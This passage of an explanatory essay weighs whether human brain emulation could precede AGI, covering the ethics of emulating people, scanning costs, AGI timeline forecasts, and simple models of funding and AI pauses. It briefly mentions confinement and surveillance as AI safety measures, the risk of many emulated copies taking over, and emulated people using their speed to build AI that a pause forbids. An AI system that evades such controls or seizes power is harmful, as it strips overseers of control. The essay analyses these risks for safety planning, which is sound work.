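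The LessWrong essay also questions whether even a perfect copy would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI, since researchers can examine a language model's internals and will have put far more effort into testing it. They could also examine every simulated neuron of an emulation, but the attempt to understand a microprocessor from its transistors suggests that they might not learn much this way. The comparison therefore depends on how well developers can align AI by then. If they can't align it reliably, even a flawed human mind might be the better choice.

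### Harm to the people copied

Known methods of scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it also destroy it, so the first human emulation would need a volunteer willing to die or the brain of someone already dead. The emulated person might also suffer.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional emulation, Emma, that a developer builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts as an incoherent average of their brains. The developer adjusts her by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Making her coherent takes the equivalent of about another million years, and she then has to undergo safety tests in a closed virtual world.

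Confinement, surveillance and changes to a system's goals are ordinary methods for making AI safe, but Bradley and Saad argue that using them on someone like Emma would seriously wrong her. They conclude there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until people have solved these ethical problems. They don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer everything Emma does.

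Their argument doesn't clearly favour developing AI first, because they also apply it to advanced successors of today's language models. But a close copy of a human brain seems more likely than a language model to be capable of suffering. The problem would also arise before anyone emulated a person, since a careful project would first emulate mice and perhaps monkeys. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them.

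Criminals could harm emulated minds more than careless developers would. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum fears that sadists would run many copies of a mind in extreme pain, and thinks this outweighs all the benefits of emulation. The risk would exist whether emulation arrived before or after advanced AI. Early emulation would bring it forward, although at first very few people could afford the computers.

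### When could researchers emulate a person?

Schons gives the following dates and costs, which he calls optimistic. His range for the smallest brains is three to eight years from early 2026.

| Brain | Neurons | Date | Rough cost |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | Under 1 million | 2029 to 2034 | $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2030s | $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

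He thinks the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer and cost ten times as much. The human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the 2090s.

Some people expect much faster progress. In a talk included in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a team could scan every synapse in a year for less than $100 million. His five years end in 2028, and so far nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to map about a thirtieth of one by 2028.

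Scanning is one of the two main bottlenecks. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Schons calculates that it has to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost about $1 billion. Proofreading a human brain at the rate achieved for the fruit fly would take 28 million person-years. Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would still leave 350,000 person-years of work.

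Even with perfect software, scanning a human brain would take an enormous amount of physical work. The LessWrong essay estimates that it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue with a polymer so that individual synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It could reduce the work to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion, though the essay's estimate assumes faster microscopes than anyone has yet used for this purpose.

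To finish in one year, a project would therefore need 16,000 microscopes, but manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable ones a year. Technicians would have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, then expand, stain and photograph each one. If they later found they hadn't recorded an important molecule, they couldn't go back and record it, because the process would have destroyed the brain.

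The other bottleneck is the learning rule. The essay proposes finding it by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then examining their molecules, which kills the neurons. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million in all, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need.

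Schons's late-2040s date may not allow for this work. He includes changes in neural wiring among the components any emulation needs, but the report he led covers them only briefly. The LessWrong essay interprets his date as referring to a model whose connections never change, which would be much less useful.

### When might AGI arrive?

According to the Foresight workshop, an emulation-first strategy requires that AGI not arrive very soon, that a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and that this effort not create other risks. The first condition looked more plausible in 2023 than it does now.

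In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

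Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. An error this large is a reason to doubt the model's new dates, but the model had underestimated the speed of progress.

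Others expect to wait longer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself rapidly without much more computing power or new data. He gives that a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years.

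If we take Schons's late 2040s to mean 2048, a human emulation would arrive about 20 years after AI that outperformed experts in 2028, 18 years after Patel's date and 8 years after Erdil's. These forecasts define advanced AI somewhat differently, but the differences are small compared with the gaps of 8 to 20 years.

AGI might shorten the wait for brain emulation by doing much of the remaining research. The LessWrong essay estimates that emulation would still arrive at least about a year after AGI. Researchers would have to work out the learning rules, test them on mice and then scan a person, mostly in that order. This might take six months if everything worked the first time and someone paid about $10 billion for equipment, but the author thinks more than a year is more realistic.

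Schons is more sceptical about how much AI would help. Tissue takes time to prepare however good the software is, and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice. His account suggests that emulation would arrive several years after AGI.

### When would funding change the order?

The following condition is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that without new funding, emulation would arrive g years after AI. If the funding brings emulation forward by b years and AI forward by a years, the new gap is g − b + a. Emulation comes first only if that number is negative, which means

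g < b − a.

The LessWrong essay estimates that $1 billion is 10 to 50 times what the world spends on emulation each year, so a $100 million grant would equal one to five years of spending. On the generous assumption that the grant brings emulation forward by the full five years, and the central estimate that it brings AI forward by 18 hours, b − a is almost exactly five years. Emulation due in 2048 would then still arrive about three years after AI due in 2040, or 13 years after AI due in 2030.

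If the project also revealed a learning rule that brought AI forward by five years, b − a would be zero, and the grant couldn't put emulation first even if the gap were small. Without such a discovery, the 18 hours hardly matter. The main obstacle is the existing gap of many years, which one grant is unlikely to close, especially since Schons expects the human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars.

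The lag after AGI is only one year because AGI would do most of the remaining work. To finish an emulation before AGI, researchers would have to work without its help, so the relevant gap is the 8 to 20 years between Schons's date and the AI forecasts.

All these dates are uncertain. AI could stall for decades, which would make it easier for emulation to come first, so a funder who thinks a long stall is likely has a better reason to support emulation. But estimates for emulation could also be off by decades, and it depends on discoveries about learning that nobody has made yet.

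### What would an emulation cost to run?

An early emulation would be far too expensive for most of the work its supporters have in mind. It would have to track about 170 trillion synapses, and the LessWrong essay estimates that storing their state would take the memory of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, within the essay's range of $20,000 to $80,000.

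An emulated senior professional running at normal speed would cost about $40,000 an hour, 200 times the roughly $200 an hour that a human one costs. One per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations by the essay's figures, or thousands of copies of a leading AI model.

The emulations also wouldn't think very fast. The simulation has to advance in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, and the chips have to exchange signals before each new step. The essay estimates that this limits an emulation to about five times human speed. In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours.

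If emulations ran at five times human speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give each one 20 years to think instead of 4,000. That could still be valuable, but a large team of living researchers could do more work in four years for much less money.

Simpler models of neurons would need less computation. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ calculations per second might be enough to match what the brain does, roughly a thousandth of what the essay's emulation needs. A developer could also train an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. Either method might reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but the essay's author doubts that an imitation would preserve how that person's beliefs and character develop over years, which is what makes a particular person worth copying.

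Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning implies that early emulations are safer because they are expensive to run. Millions of copies of one person can't take over if the world's computers can run only a few thousand. But 50 emulated people also can't check every decision that AI systems make or reduce companies' demand for AI. The remaining case for an early emulation has to rest on something it can do that living people with good AI tools can't, such as repeating a decision from exactly the same state of mind.

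### What if governments paused AI?

Emulation could matter most during a pause in AI development, because emulation research could continue in the meantime. Some AI researchers now want such a pause. Lifland and colleagues call for AI companies to stop or substantially slow developing leading models, ideally followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment catch up.

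The LessWrong essay models a pause that begins once AI is good enough to help build an emulation. It assumes the pause has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, and that building an emulation takes T months. A grant made beforehand shortens the work by Δ months. The grant makes a difference only if the pause collapses between months T − Δ and T, after the faster project has finished but before the slower one would have. If the pause lasts longer, emulation arrives in time without the grant, and if it collapses sooner, emulation is too late even with the grant.

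The chance that the pause survives for T months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. For a small Δ, the chance that the grant makes a difference is therefore about

hΔ × e^(−hT).

Raising h makes a collapse in any given month more likely, but also makes it less likely that the pause lasts long enough for the grant to matter. The two effects balance when h = 1/T, which means that the average pause lasts exactly as long as the work. The chance then reaches its maximum,

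Δ / (e × T).

The essay estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save only 0.3 months, because AGI would redo most of the research better. With T at 12 months, the maximum is 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The chance is smaller for shorter and longer pauses:

| Average length of the pause | Chance that saving 0.3 months makes a difference |
|---|---:|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
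| 3 years | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

The essay uses 0.3% because nobody can time a grant to suit the pause. It then assumes a 1% chance that the world agrees on a pause and that emulations prove useful during it, and that getting them in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three numbers gives a benefit of 0.0003 percentage points.

The essay doesn't compare this benefit with the harm from speeding up AI, which it considers negligible, but the benefit is even smaller. In the earlier example, the grant's 18 hours of acceleration raised the risk by about 0.004 points, more than ten times the benefit. The grant would break even only if a year's acceleration raised the risk by no more than about 0.14 points, instead of the 2 points assumed there. This comparison leaves out any chance that AI stalls on its own and emulation overtakes it.

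The 1% figure is a guess, and the recent calls for a pause are a reason to raise it. At 10%, the benefit would be 0.003 points, close to the harm. Smaller grants do better per dollar in the essay's model, because the first $10 million saves half as much time as $100 million. A funder who accepted the model would therefore make only a small grant for emulation, if any.

If the pause began before AGI, researchers would have to build the emulation themselves, so T might be 20 years instead of one, but their earlier work would also keep more of its value. If a grant saved one year out of 20, its chance of making a difference would be at most 1 / (2.718 × 20), or 1.8%, about twice the essay's figure. It would reach that maximum only if the pause lasted about 20 years on average. In Emma's story, governments ban larger AI models after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and the first human emulation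 arrives around 2080.

That ban doesn't stop emulation research, because it covers only AI models above a certain level. A real agreement might limit large data centres instead, which could also block emulations, since a single one would need 20,000 advanced chips. The countries involved would have to exempt emulations and check that nobody used the exempted chips to train AI. They would also have to apply the ban to the emulated people, who could otherwise use their extra speed to design the systems that the pause was meant to prevent.
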